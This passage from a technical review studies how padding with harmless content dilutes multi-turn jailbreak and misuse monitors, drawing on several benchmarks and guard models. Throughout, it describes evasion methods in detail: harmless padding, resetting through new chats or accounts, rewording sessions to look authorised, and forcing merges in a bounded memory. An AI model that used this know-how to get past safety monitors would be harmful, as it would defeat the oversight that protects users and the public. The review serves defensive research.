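The way a message is split therefore matters more than the noisy-OR formula. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the good words through the message instead of adding them at the end, recall for the filter that split emails in the middle dropped further, to 50.6%. The filter that sorted words by type was unaffected, because it ignores their position. Chat turns have the same weakness as email halves, because the user decides where each turn begins and ends. An attacker can put harmless text inside a suspicious turn as well as around it. If the per-turn scorer averages over the text, this padding lowers the turn's score before noisy-OR combines it with the others.

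Discarding all harmless content isn't a good solution either. When Jorgensen and colleagues dropped the neutral and innocent parts, good words had no effect, but recall never exceeded 75.7%. Innocent words help a filter recognise legitimate mail, and without them it needs stronger evidence to label a message spam.

In the most extreme test, the attacker knew the training data and the words the filter used, and added every useful good word to every spam message. Recall fell to 74.3% even for the filter with the best split, which sorted words by type, and to below 6% for the filters that classified each email as a whole. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all of these filters defeated for practical purposes.

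Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was frequent retraining. Their attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%, and retraining on altered messages brought it back to roughly the original level. Jorgensen and colleagues confirmed that retraining helps, but only if spammers keep using the same good words. With 30 or more good words in the training spam, those words began to make a message look more like spam. A chat attacker can pad with almost any subject, and each time retraining makes a monitor treat a subject as suspicious, false alarms become more likely for people who ask about it for ordinary reasons.

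## Judging the whole conversation instead of adding up scores

The rules so far, from the plain average to noisy-OR, reduce each turn to a number and combine the numbers with a fixed formula. A sequence model also takes in one turn at a time, but it learns from labelled conversations what to keep and what to forget. A full-transcript guard reads the whole conversation before giving a verdict. Ma and colleagues' history check is a simple version that reads the turns in order and answers only "safe" or "unsafe".

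### What padding has to change

A common sequence model is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It keeps a list of numbers as its memory and updates each of them at every turn:

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) × h(t − 1) + z(t) × n(t)

Here h is the memory, n(t) is the new value based on the current turn, and z(t) is a gate between 0 and 1. The network recalculates z at each turn from the turn's content and the existing memory. If z were constant, h would be an ordinary moving average, and at a z of 0.2 only about 1% of an old value would be left after twenty harmless turns. If the network has learned to set z to 0.01 for harmless turns, 82% is left. The number of harmless turns then matters less than whether their content raises z.

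Most full-transcript guards use attention, which weights every token in the transcript with the same softmax formula as the harm-weighted pool. Enough padding can therefore still draw weight away from the harmful part. Padding that attracts more attention, such as an innocent explanation for the earlier questions, might do the same with far fewer words.

### A benchmark with equal lengths

Mishra and colleagues define conversational risk accumulation using a score g, which looks at one turn alone, and a score G, which also uses the history. A session has the problem if it meets three conditions:

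- The session as a whole violates the policy.
- The score g stays below its alarm level at every turn.
- Some score G reaches its own alarm level at one or more turns.

The last condition adds very little because the definition doesn't restrict G, so a function that just flags that one session would satisfy the condition. The definition also depends on g, because a better per-turn filter leaves fewer sessions that qualify.

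Their monitor computes three signals. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the opening request and a summary of the conversation so far, so it is 0 when the subject hasn't changed. The information signal comes from the record of sensitive details that the model has revealed. The compliance signal measures how quickly the model's refusals have become rarer over the last six turns. The simplest version of the monitor scales each signal to lie between 0 and 1 and adds them with fixed weights:

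score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × information + 0.20 × compliance

Padding that returns to the opening subject can lower drift. Six harmless turns in a row also push every earlier refusal out of the six-turn window used for the compliance signal.

The learned version, CRA-Net, is a GRU with about 52,000 parameters. At each turn it receives the three signals and five other numbers, including the length of the reply and the score from any existing per-turn filter. A training penalty discourages the network from storing the conversation's length in its memory, because it could use that length as a shortcut.

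Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench to test these detectors. Every session has eight user turns, and the attacks have harmless counterparts on the same topics, so a detector should not be able to identify an attack by its length or subject. The extended version has 2,000 sessions in five families. In the context-stuffing family, each attack places a harmful request among long harmless turns on other subjects, and the harmless counterpart omits that request. The test set includes about 80 sessions from this family.

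| Detector | AUROC on context stuffing |
|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | 0.255 |
| Highest drift score | 0.792 |
| CRA-Net | 0.974 |
| Small network using the highest value of each input | 1.000 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B), full transcript | 1.000 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B), full transcript | 1.000 |

Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, are safety classifiers that weren't trained on this benchmark. The fixed sum did worse than guessing, so the stuffed attacks usually scored below their harmless counterparts. Drift alone ranked them fairly well, so the other signals must have outweighed it.

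The small network's perfect score is a reason for caution. The network ignores the order of the turns and keeps only the highest value that each input reached, so harmless turns can't dilute the evidence. If those highest values are enough for a perfect score, the harmful turn probably stood out by itself, and the task was closer to finding one bad turn than to adding up faint evidence. Mishra and colleagues also describe a test that places harmless turns between the fragments of an attack, but they give no figures for it.

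CRA-Net needs examples of padding in its training data. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on only the other four families, its AUROC on context stuffing fell from 0.974 to 0.64. Two variants that discourage the network from learning features specific to one family scored 0.76 and 0.46. In an earlier version with three families, rephrasing the template sentences lowered CRA-Net's AUROC from 0.993 to 0.829, so some of its apparent skill came from recognising the templates.

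### From synthetic attacks to human ones

Mishra and colleagues then took the detectors trained on synthetic sessions and ran them on 750 human-written attacks and 222 real harmless chats, all with three user turns. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.997 and CRA-Net 0.919, but Llama Guard 3 fell from 0.996 on the whole synthetic test set to 0.695. A nearly perfect result on synthetic attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a guard will detect human-written ones.

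CRA-Net's 0.919 also overstates how well it would have worked in use. With the alarm threshold chosen on synthetic sessions, it caught only 21% of the human attacks, at a false positive rate of 1.8%. The attacks and the harmless chats also came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart. Three turns also leave almost no room for padding.

Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on real harmless chats. For a variant of CRA-Net, they report that a threshold of 0.492 flagged none of 1,000 such chats and caught every attack in the synthetic test set. But at 0.476, less than 0.02 lower, the same variant flagged all 1,000 chats, which would make the monitor useless. The reported recall also rises from 90% to 100% as the threshold goes up, which is impossible if both figures come from the same scores.

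### When the transcript gets long

The guards' perfect scores on eight-turn conversations don't carry over to long texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful samples in Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. They used only passages that a set of guards had all rated safe. Across 13 guard models, average recall fell from 76% to 25%. The table shows recall for three of these models.

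| Guard | 250 words | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict setting) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard (20B) | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |

To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole text with copies of the harmful sample. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution. In the six guards they examined more closely, the harmful part still received between a fifth and a third of its original attention at the greatest length, when the text had grown 128-fold. A plain average would have diluted it far more.

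A further experiment supports the same explanation. Recall rose from 48% to 70% when Chen and colleagues let these guards see only the harmful sample, and dropped to 24% when they kept an equal amount of random filler instead.

A lower alarm threshold for long texts might recover some of the lost recall, as it did for the mean score that Bosco and Srinivasan recalibrated. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 8% of harmless samples at 250 words but only 2% at 32,000, so its verdicts had shifted towards "safe" for harmless texts as well as harmful ones. The filler was also a single block of encyclopedia text, and a guard might lose less recall in a chat where markers separate the turns.

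As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose splitting the text into chunks and judging each one. They also propose sharpening the attention of the parts of the model that already focus on harmful text. Across five benchmarks and six guards, chunking improved average performance by 22% and sharpening by 13%. Chunking has the same weaknesses as the short windows discussed earlier, including extra false alarms. For example, if a guard has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless chunk, and one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole text, it will flag 28% of harmless texts with 32 chunks.

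### Summarising each turn first

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* presents a design from Zscaler, a security company, that uses less compute. One network converts each message into a summary of 768 numbers. Another applies attention to the summaries to find patterns across the conversation, and can also use individual words. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, comparing all pairs of tokens requires about 38 million comparisons per layer. Comparing tokens only within each message requires 1.6 million, and attention over the summaries adds little to that.

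On 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. Replacing the attention layers with a simple average of the summaries lowered recall to 75.6% and raised false positives to 4.6%. Dilution probably accounts for much of the difference, although the averaging version also loses the order of the messages. The general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of attacks with 5.8% false positives, but it had no training on similar data.

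The benchmark includes 729 conversations in which a single harmful message appears late in a harmless conversation, and 268 of these are 19 to 31 messages long. These conversations are close to padding attacks, but the published results cover only the benchmark as a whole. The detector missed about 465 of the 5,856 attacks, so its recall on the 729 conversations could be anywhere from about 36%, if all the misses were among them, to 100%, if none were. There are also no separate results for long conversations in general, including 828 slow escalations and 278 harmless chats that the benchmark uses to check for a bias against length.

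The position of the harmful message also matters. In attacks, the detector gave late user messages up to 16 times as much attention as it did in safe conversations. This works well when the harmful message comes late, as it does by design in these 729 cases, but it could be a disadvantage when harmless turns follow the harmful one. The detector's 24-turn limit also counts the user's message and the reply separately, so it keeps only the latest 12 turns as counted here. Twelve harmless turns after a suspicious one therefore remove it from view, however well the attention works.

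### Harmless test data that is too easy

Synthetic harmless conversations can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Sheta and colleagues first tested their adapted gradient-based detector, the one that lost accuracy on Llama 3.1 as they gave it more context, against 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. With three-turn windows, its AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.76 against real chats. The synthetic conversations were polished exchanges about subjects such as cooking and travel, and most had only two turns. They were easier to distinguish from the attacks because they differed in length as well as content.

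Sheta and colleagues deliberately kept the jailbreak templates and role-play tests that appeared in the real chats, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, and 0.76 could be slightly too low. Even so, the detector was far from usable. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught 51% of the human-written attacks when it scored single turns and 32% when it scored the whole history.

Sheta and colleagues tried three ways to remove the effect of harmless context. They subtracted the signal that the context produced, removed patterns common in harmless chats, and built the unsafe reference from multi-turn attacks. Each did worse than the plain three-turn version. Subtracting the context's signal apparently also removed part of the unsafe signal, which suggests that harmless and harmful text overlap too much in this measurement for a simple correction.

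Their detector reads only the user's messages, which helps explain why it failed against the automated Crescendo attacks. In the successful attacks, the user's questions were calm and formal, and the harmful details appeared in the model's replies. Llama Guard 3, which is designed to judge replies as well, did even worse when given only the user's messages, with an AUROC below 0.2.

### Blocking the reply that completes the harm

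TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues built, checks each drafted reply before the user sees it. It looks for the first turn t at which

Suff(x(t), g) = 1

where g is the harmful goal and x(t) contains the earlier turns, the new question and the drafted reply. Suff is 1 if that information is enough for a capable person to achieve the goal. Harmless turns can't lower this quantity, because they don't take back anything the user has already learned. The monitor doesn't know g, however, so it has to estimate from the conversation whether the moment has come, and padding could still affect that estimate.

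Shen and colleagues used an automated attacker to produce 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, each labelled with the decisive turn. They added 8,000 harmless conversations with similar vocabulary. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, first on the labels and then by reinforcement learning. The model was rewarded for letting harmless replies through and for blocking at the decisive turn, and penalized for blocking too early or too late.

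| Monitor | Attacks missed | Blocked early | Blocked at the decisive turn | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 reading only the user's questions | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 39.1% |
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 16.6% |

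Both guard families had perfect scores on context stuffing, yet here they missed most attacks. They can recognise a hidden harmful request, but they mostly miss a set of acceptable answers that add up to a dangerous one. Training on whole-conversation labels reduced the misses, and the resulting monitor learned which conversations end badly, but not when they become dangerous. It blocked most attacks too early and also blocked 39% of harmless conversations.

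Counting early blocks, which also stop the attack, TurnGate stopped 82% of attacks. It also blocked one in six harmless conversations, which would be far too many in an ordinary chat service. But these were unusually difficult cases, so everyday conversations should trigger it less often. TurnGate misses more attacks in subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity.

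Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against an attacker that returns to an earlier point after a block and tries another route. The attacker succeeded in 26% of cases with up to five attempts and in just under 68% with up to 25. It looks for better questions but doesn't pad the conversation with unrelated turns. Given how much recall the guards lost in long texts, a small model might well lose track of fragments separated by many harmless turns.

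### When a cheap running score is still worth having

CRA-Net itself takes 0.2 milliseconds per eight-turn session, but its inputs add the 73 milliseconds per turn mentioned earlier. In a small timing test by Mishra and colleagues, the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 read an entire eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. At that length, the learned running score saves almost no time. Qwen3Guard took longer, about 1.2 seconds per session on an ordinary processor. Shen and colleagues describe TurnGate's delay as negligible, but TurnGate judges a finished draft, so the service can't show the reply word by word as the model writes it.

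Mishra and colleagues also had the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini judge full transcripts. It ranked every session in the three-family benchmark correctly, at 1 to 3 seconds and about $0.0003 per session. They consider this too expensive to deploy at even moderate scale, but that seems too pessimistic. Judging a million sessions a day would cost about $300 if the model read each one once at the end. A verdict after every turn would cost at least $1,350, because the model would reread the earlier turns each time and so read 36 turns per session instead of 8. That is probably still small compared with the cost of generating the conversations. The delay and the need to send private conversations to another company are bigger obstacles.

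Rereading a long conversation after every turn takes a lot of computation. A guard that starts from the beginning after each of 128 turns reads 8,256 turns in total, while a simple running score processes each turn once. Caching can avoid much of the repeated work, but guards still lose recall in long texts and still miss turns that have dropped out of a fixed window. A running score is therefore most useful for long sessions, agents that take hundreds of steps, and services that can store a number but not the text.

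One compromise is to compute the lightweight score on every turn and call the guard only when the score rises. Padding can defeat this by keeping the score low enough that the guard never runs. Random checks would partly fix the problem. If the system also calls the guard on 5% of turns chosen at random, any 50 turns have a 92% chance of including at least one check, and padding can't reduce that chance.

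A monitor could also use the per-turn scores to select what the guard reads. It might permanently keep the highest-scoring turns of a conversation, with the replies they received, and show them to the guard together, without the padding. The experiment in which guards saw only the harmful sample suggests that this would help, though the experimenters already knew which part was harmful. In a real conversation, the per-turn scorer would have to find the harmful part, and a fragment that looks completely innocent would never reach the guard.

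## Padding across sessions and accounts

A running score usually covers one conversation and starts at zero in the next. If five hits trigger the alarm, an attacker who has made four can open a new chat. This is quicker than padding, and it also defeats triggers that never decay, because a count, a floor or a permanent block lasts only as long as the conversation.

A new chat doesn't contain the earlier answers, so the attacker has to paste in any that the model needs. This hardly matters in a decomposition attack, since the attacker can combine the answers outside the chat. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who seek remote jobs under false identities. They ask for cover letters and help with interview questions, and each request looks like part of an ordinary job application.

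The scope of a score, meaning the set of turns it covers, therefore matters as much as its formula.

| Scope | What resets the score | Who suffers from a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A new chat | One user, in one chat |
| Session | Ending the session | One user, until the session ends |
| Account | A new account | Everyone who uses the account |
| Organisation | A new organisation account | Everyone who uses the organisation's product |

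Li's system keeps two risk scores for an AI agent. Incoming and outgoing messages count towards a conversation score, while prompts and tool results count towards a session score, which the system clears when the session ends. Li separated the scores so that unrelated sessions on the same channel wouldn't share risk. This protects harmless users, but an attacker can clear the session score by ending the session, without waiting for its entries to expire.

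### Attacks spread over many sessions

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested whether a language model can find attacks by reading across sessions. A session here is one self-contained chat with an AI agent. The agents have seven roles, such as customer support and code review, each with a short policy on what the agent may do. The benchmark has 54 scenarios, and each is a series of sessions with one agent:

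- 26 are attacks with 22 to 40 messages each, of which about four on average belong to the attack.
- 14 are ordinary harmless work.
- 14 are harmless but resemble an attack, for example because a long run of routine approvals ends with one more request.

In one type of attack, the agent lists files in one session, summarises a file in another and sends the summary to an outside address in a third. The messages also contain padding, and the harmful request typically makes up 2% to 20% of the text. Harmless messages contain the same kind of padding, so a detector can't identify the attack by message length.

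The scenarios come in two versions. In the dilution set, every attack has at least one session that looks suspicious by itself, but a detector can miss it among the harmless ones. To make the cross-session set, Azarafrooz had a stronger model reword the suspicious sessions until a judge that read each one alone no longer flagged them. The rewording kept details that link the sessions, such as file paths and web addresses.

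It succeeded for 90 of 113 sessions, which left 12 attacks in which no single session looked suspicious. (Azarafrooz also gives the number of these attacks as 14, but the results match 12.) The other 14 attacks still have at least one suspicious session, so fewer than half of the attacks in the cross-session set are visible only across sessions.

Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The session judge reads each session alone and flags the scenario if any session breaks the policy. The full-log judge reads every message at once, in order. The bounded-memory judge reads only the messages that a filter has picked out as unusual.

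| | Session judge | Full-log judge | Bounded-memory judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, dilution set | 26 of 26 | 23 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Attacks caught, cross-session set | 14 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 19 of 26 |
| Of these, one session still suspicious | 14 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Of these, visible only across sessions | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Ordinary harmless scenarios flagged | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
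| Attack-like harmless scenarios flagged | 9 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The session judge and the full-log judge each lost a little under half of their recall between the two sets. The session judge's loss was expected, because the rewording targeted it. The full-log judge's loss is more surprising, since it wasn't the target and its input included every message.

### Why more context did not help

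The logs were never too long for the model. Even the longest filled only 15% of its context window.

The wording was part of the problem because the reworded sessions presented each step as authorised work, such as a scheduled test. Both judges often accepted that explanation even though the linking details were still there. The two judges are the same model with different instructions, so an explanation that works on one will probably work on the other.

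Dilution accounted for the rest. In six attacks on the cross-session set, the session judge still flagged at least one session, but the full-log judge, which received that session along with 20 to 40 others, did not flag the attack. The same happened in three attacks on the dilution set.

### A memory for unusual messages

The bounded-memory judge tests a remedy for dilution, which is to remove harmless messages before the model reads anything. For each agent role, a language model first writes example messages that comply with the policy. An embedding model turns each example into a list of numbers, and the system calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists. A new message x then gets the surprise score

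s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This score, s(x), increases with the message's distance from typical compliant messages, relative to how much those messages vary. About 90% of the compliant examples score below a threshold τ. If s(x) exceeds τ, the system stores the message with weight s(x) − τ.

Stored weights never decay and harmless messages can't lower them, so ordinary padding doesn't affect evidence already in memory. The weak point is the memory's limit of 50 entries. When it overflows, the system merges the two entries with the smallest squared distance divided by combined weight, and the judge then sees only one message from the merged entry. An attacker could try to force such merges by sending many unusual but harmless messages. Dividing by combined weight makes this worse, because if two pairs are equally similar, the system merges the more suspicious pair first.

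The experiment didn't test this weakness. No attack had more than 40 messages, so the memory can't have overflowed. The improvement over the full log must have come from the filter, the order of the messages or the judge's instructions, which also differed. Azarafrooz leaves open how much the instructions contributed.

Most of the improvement was also on attacks that are detectable from a single session. The bounded-memory judge caught 13 of these 14 attacks, while the full-log judge caught 8. Of the 12 attacks that no single session reveals, the bounded-memory judge caught only one more than the full-log judge. So the filter recovers evidence that harmless messages had obscured, but it does little to connect attack fragments across sessions.

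Even the overall improvement is uncertain, because there are so few attacks. The two judges disagreed on eight attacks in the cross-session set. The bounded-memory judge caught seven of them, and the full-log judge caught the other. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz calls the figures directional, and they come from synthetic data and one family of models.

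The filter takes little compute because it needs one embedding per message and one calibration per agent role. Running the judge after every message takes more. A service can normally reuse its computation for the part of a prompt that hasn't changed, but this memory is sorted by weight, so the model has to reprocess everything below a new entry. On average, only 44% of the list stayed in place from one check to the next. The test used the finished memory for each scenario, so it doesn't show whether an alarm would have come before the harm.

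### Monitoring accounts

A provider has to keep a record for the account to connect a user's sessions. OpenAI said in a 2025 report, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, that it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) considers the possibility that a user combines permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. When an account reaches a set level of biological, chemical or cybersecurity risk, OpenAI may review it more closely, automatically and sometimes by hand. It can then add monitoring, block more requests, restrict certain capabilities, ask the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, or suspend or ban the account. The thresholds aren't public, and OpenAI says they vary by product and will change. It calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts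 that such enforcement may flag some valuable defensive work.

ChatGPT also carries some evidence from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. So far this work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the absolute gains are unknown.

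Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a real case similar to padding across accounts. Three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with unrelated customer requests, which made it harder to detect. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

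Anthropic traced the campaigns through clues such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, network addresses and request metadata. Adding harmless requests doesn't hide a shared payment method, so padding weakens this kind of evidence less than it would weaken an average risk score.

If the accounts share no such clues, the provider may have no way to connect them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations in which three accounts each ask for one part of a task. In the first, one person controls all three accounts and combines the answers. In the second, the accounts belong to three strangers who each need only their own part. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both situations, no rule based on that information can tell them apart.

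Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, allowing each to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated requests. None stopped the attacks. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs something more, such as reliable proof of identity or a cost for opening new accounts.

A provider also sees only the activity on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that people behind harmful campaigns may use different AI models at different stages.

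### The price of a longer memory

If the count covers a whole account, false alarms accumulate as the account gets older. The count described earlier, with a limit of five hits, raises a false alarm in 56% of harmless 500-turn conversations, and someone who has one 20-turn conversation a day reaches 500 turns in 25 days. Restarting the count with every conversation reduces the rate to about one false alarm in 700,000 of these 20-turn conversations.

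The session judge in Azarafrooz's test has the same problem, because one flagged session flags the whole scenario. It flagged 3 of the 14 ordinary harmless scenarios, which have roughly 17 sessions each. That corresponds to a false alarm in about 1.4% of sessions. At that rate, if errors are independent, 76% of harmless accounts would have at least one false alarm within 100 sessions.

Dividing the count by the amount of use would make dilution possible again, this time by a year of harmless conversations. Letting the evidence expire after a few months would help harmless users, but it would also help attackers who are willing to wait.

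Shared accounts are also a problem, because a business that builds a product on a model may send all its customers' requests through one organisation account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity can cause the whole organisation to temporarily lose access to certain models. If the business sends a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

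These identifiers are optional. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, they don't carry over between interfaces or sessions, so the business has to send the same one each time. For a clear violation, OpenAI blocks the identifier completely and currently has no way to unblock it. It also asks businesses to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, since the block would otherwise achieve little.

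Sun and colleagues point out that linking accounts can also cause false alarms, because harmless requests from unrelated people can look like an attack when a monitor merges them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a ban may extend to a user's other accounts and that the company may take steps to detect new ones. If a link is wrong, someone could lose their account because of a stranger's behaviour. Trained reviewers assess flagged accounts in context and users can appeal, which should catch some of these mistakes.

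A longer memory also means storing personal data for longer. A score alone reveals little, but reviewers and people who appeal need a record of what raised it. That record is likely to be sensitive, because it contains the most alarming things a person has written, including fiction and questions asked in distress.

OpenAI keeps its safety summaries only briefly and uses them only for serious concerns. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contain errors that could affect later conversations. OpenAI recommends hashing user identifiers, which replaces an email address, for example, with a code computed from it. This hides the address, but the code has to stay the same for monitoring to work, so it still links everything the person does in that product.

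Keeping less information weakens monitoring. OpenAI's monitor for misbehaving agents can't connect requests that lack a persistent conversation identifier, so it can't follow the whole sequence or pause it automatically. Stronger identity checks would make it harder to start again with a new account, but Sun and colleagues list less access and less privacy among the drawbacks. People without accepted documents, or with good reasons to stay anonymous, might not be able to use the service.

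## How well the defences have been tested

The most direct way to test a detector against padding is to keep the suspicious part of an attack fixed and add harmless material. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) does this with single prompts. It adds harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones and asks a language model to pick out the harmful ones. On three datasets, Llama 3 found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew, and more of its picks were wrong. The experiment varies the number of harmless sentences rather than the proportion of harmful text because that proportion can also fall when there are fewer harmful sentences.

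Few tests of conversation monitors have this design.

| Padding in the test | Work | Form of the padding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount varied | Bosco and Srinivasan | Sentences after a harmful prompt | Depends on pooling and threshold |
| Amount varied | Chen and colleagues | Encyclopedia text around a harmful sample | Recall falls |
| Amount varied | *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* | Sentences among harmful ones | Recall and precision fall |
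| Amount varied | *Reassembling Distributed Risk* | Requests before a harmful one | No systematic loss |
| One attack type | Corll | Harmless opening turns | 15 of 100 missed |
| One attack type | Mishra and colleagues | Long turns around a harmful request | From below chance to perfect |
| One attack type | Azarafrooz | Harmless sessions around suspicious ones | 0 to 3 of 26 missed |
| None | Tan and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, Li, *SafeDream* | | |

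Of the four works that vary the amount of padding, only *Reassembling Distributed Risk* adds whole turns. It adds at most eight, and its defence isn't a running risk score. None of these experiments shows how well a decaying sum, a CUSUM or a count detects attacks as the padding between suspicious turns increases. The harder benchmark from Pramod and colleagues places harmless requests between fragments, but only at one fixed density.

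Some of the monitors in the last row were tested in other ways. Tan and colleagues reworded their attacks to make the intent less explicit. On four models, the gate on users' messages stopped every directly worded attack, but 5% to 12% of the reworded ones still got harmful help. The gate on the model's answers let through less than 1% of either kind. This is useful evidence about the per-turn scorer, but not about the rule for combining scores, which is what padding exploits.

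### An interleaving test without figures

Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment that would fill much of this gap. It changes the attacks in their test set in three ways: inserting harmless turns between the user's fragments, rewording messages so that the subject seems to drift less, and removing names from the assistant's replies. They say they report how far each change moves the average session score and how much later detection comes, but the paper gives no figures for any of them. They still cite these tests as their evidence on adaptive attackers and as part of the support for their main claims. They also name the script that makes the changes, so the results may exist.

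The planned measurements would need some care. A session's score is the highest value it reaches at any turn, so harmless turns after that peak can't lower it. Padding can also distort the paper's measure of delay, which is the number of turns left when the alarm goes off. Suppose an eight-turn attack triggers the alarm at its fourth turn, with four turns left. If the attacker adds a harmless turn after each of the eight, and the alarm comes at the attack's fifth turn, seven turns are left. The warning looks earlier, although the attacker has had one more answer. Counting the answers the attacker gets before the alarm would avoid this.

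CRA-Net, their learned detector, takes the turn number as an input and was trained only on eight-turn sessions. Doubling the length could therefore change its score even if the content of the added turns had no effect. To separate the effect of length from that of content, the experimenters would have to lengthen the harmless sessions as well.

### Conversation length as a shortcut

Padding affects any detector that is sensitive to conversation length, whatever the harmless turns contain. In CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations, turn count alone identifies gradual attacks with an AUROC of 1.0, because all 750 attacks have three user turns and the other 1,050 conversations have one.

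Mishra and colleagues recognised the problem and used CoSafe only for diagnosis. Their fixed weighted sum reached an AUROC of 0.9999 on CoSafe. When they compared the same attacks with 132 real harmless chats of three turns each, the AUROC fell to 0.083, so the attacks nearly always scored lower than the harmless chats. They attribute this to the drift signal, which responds to changes of subject rather than to harm. A threshold chosen on CoSafe also flagged all 120 ordinary chats in a separate sample.

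GPT-4o-mini ranked every session correctly on the researchers' own three-family benchmark but scored only 0.66 on CoSafe, lower than a detector that just counts turns. The likely reason is that many of CoSafe's one-turn conversations are direct attacks, so a judge that recognises them as harmful scores worse.

CRA-Net, trained with a penalty for using length, reached an AUROC of 0.992 on the length-matched conversations. Mishra and colleagues also report that it flagged 45% of the harmless chats at 90% recall. These figures are inconsistent, because a detector with that many false alarms at that recall can't have an AUROC above 0.955. The threshold may have come from other data.

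Length can also mislead in the opposite direction, when successful attacks are shorter than failed ones. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, ran 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four models, with a limit of eight turns. They embedded each message as a point and trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones by the shape of the path through those points. The AUROC was 0.991. However, successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight. Removing the turn count from the inputs made no difference, because the total length of the path carries the same information.

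Ozmen and Majumdar then cut every conversation to its first six turns, and the AUROC dropped to between 0.65 and 0.70. Length may not explain the whole drop. Only 2,926 conversations were long enough to keep, and 22% of them were successful attacks, compared with 70% before. This removed the quick successes, which may have been the easiest to recognise. The study also contains no harmless chats, so it doesn't measure how well the classifiers find attacks in ordinary traffic. Its advice to report results with and without equal lengths, and to treat the gap as a measure of how much the results depend on length, still applies to padding tests.

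The two datasets show how turn count can distort a padding test. In CoSafe, the longer conversations are the attacks, so a detector that had learned this would rate a padded attack as more suspicious and appear robust. That apparent robustness would disappear once harmless users had long conversations too. In the *PsychoPass* data, the longer conversations are the failures, so a detector trained on that data would misclassify a padded success as a failure and appear fragile.

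This pattern is weaker in real traffic. Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 English conversations from WildChat and found 59 that a moderation system marked as escalating. Turn count alone distinguished these from 59 harmless conversations better than the purpose-built monitor, a fixed weighted sum, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.59. The sample is too small to conclude much about either detector.

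### How many alarms are real

Corll reports that 81.5% of the conversations the detector flagged were attacks, and concludes that its patterns are specific enough for production. But attacks made up 5.5% of the test set, far more than a normal service would see. The share of flags that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are:

share of real flags = π × recall ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

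Here π is the share of conversations that are attacks. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the detector's 90.8% recall and 1.2% false positive rate produce the roughly 130 false alarms per correct flag mentioned earlier, so under 1% of its flags are correct. If attacks were as common as the escalating conversations in WildChat, about one in 3,400, only 2% of its flags would be correct.

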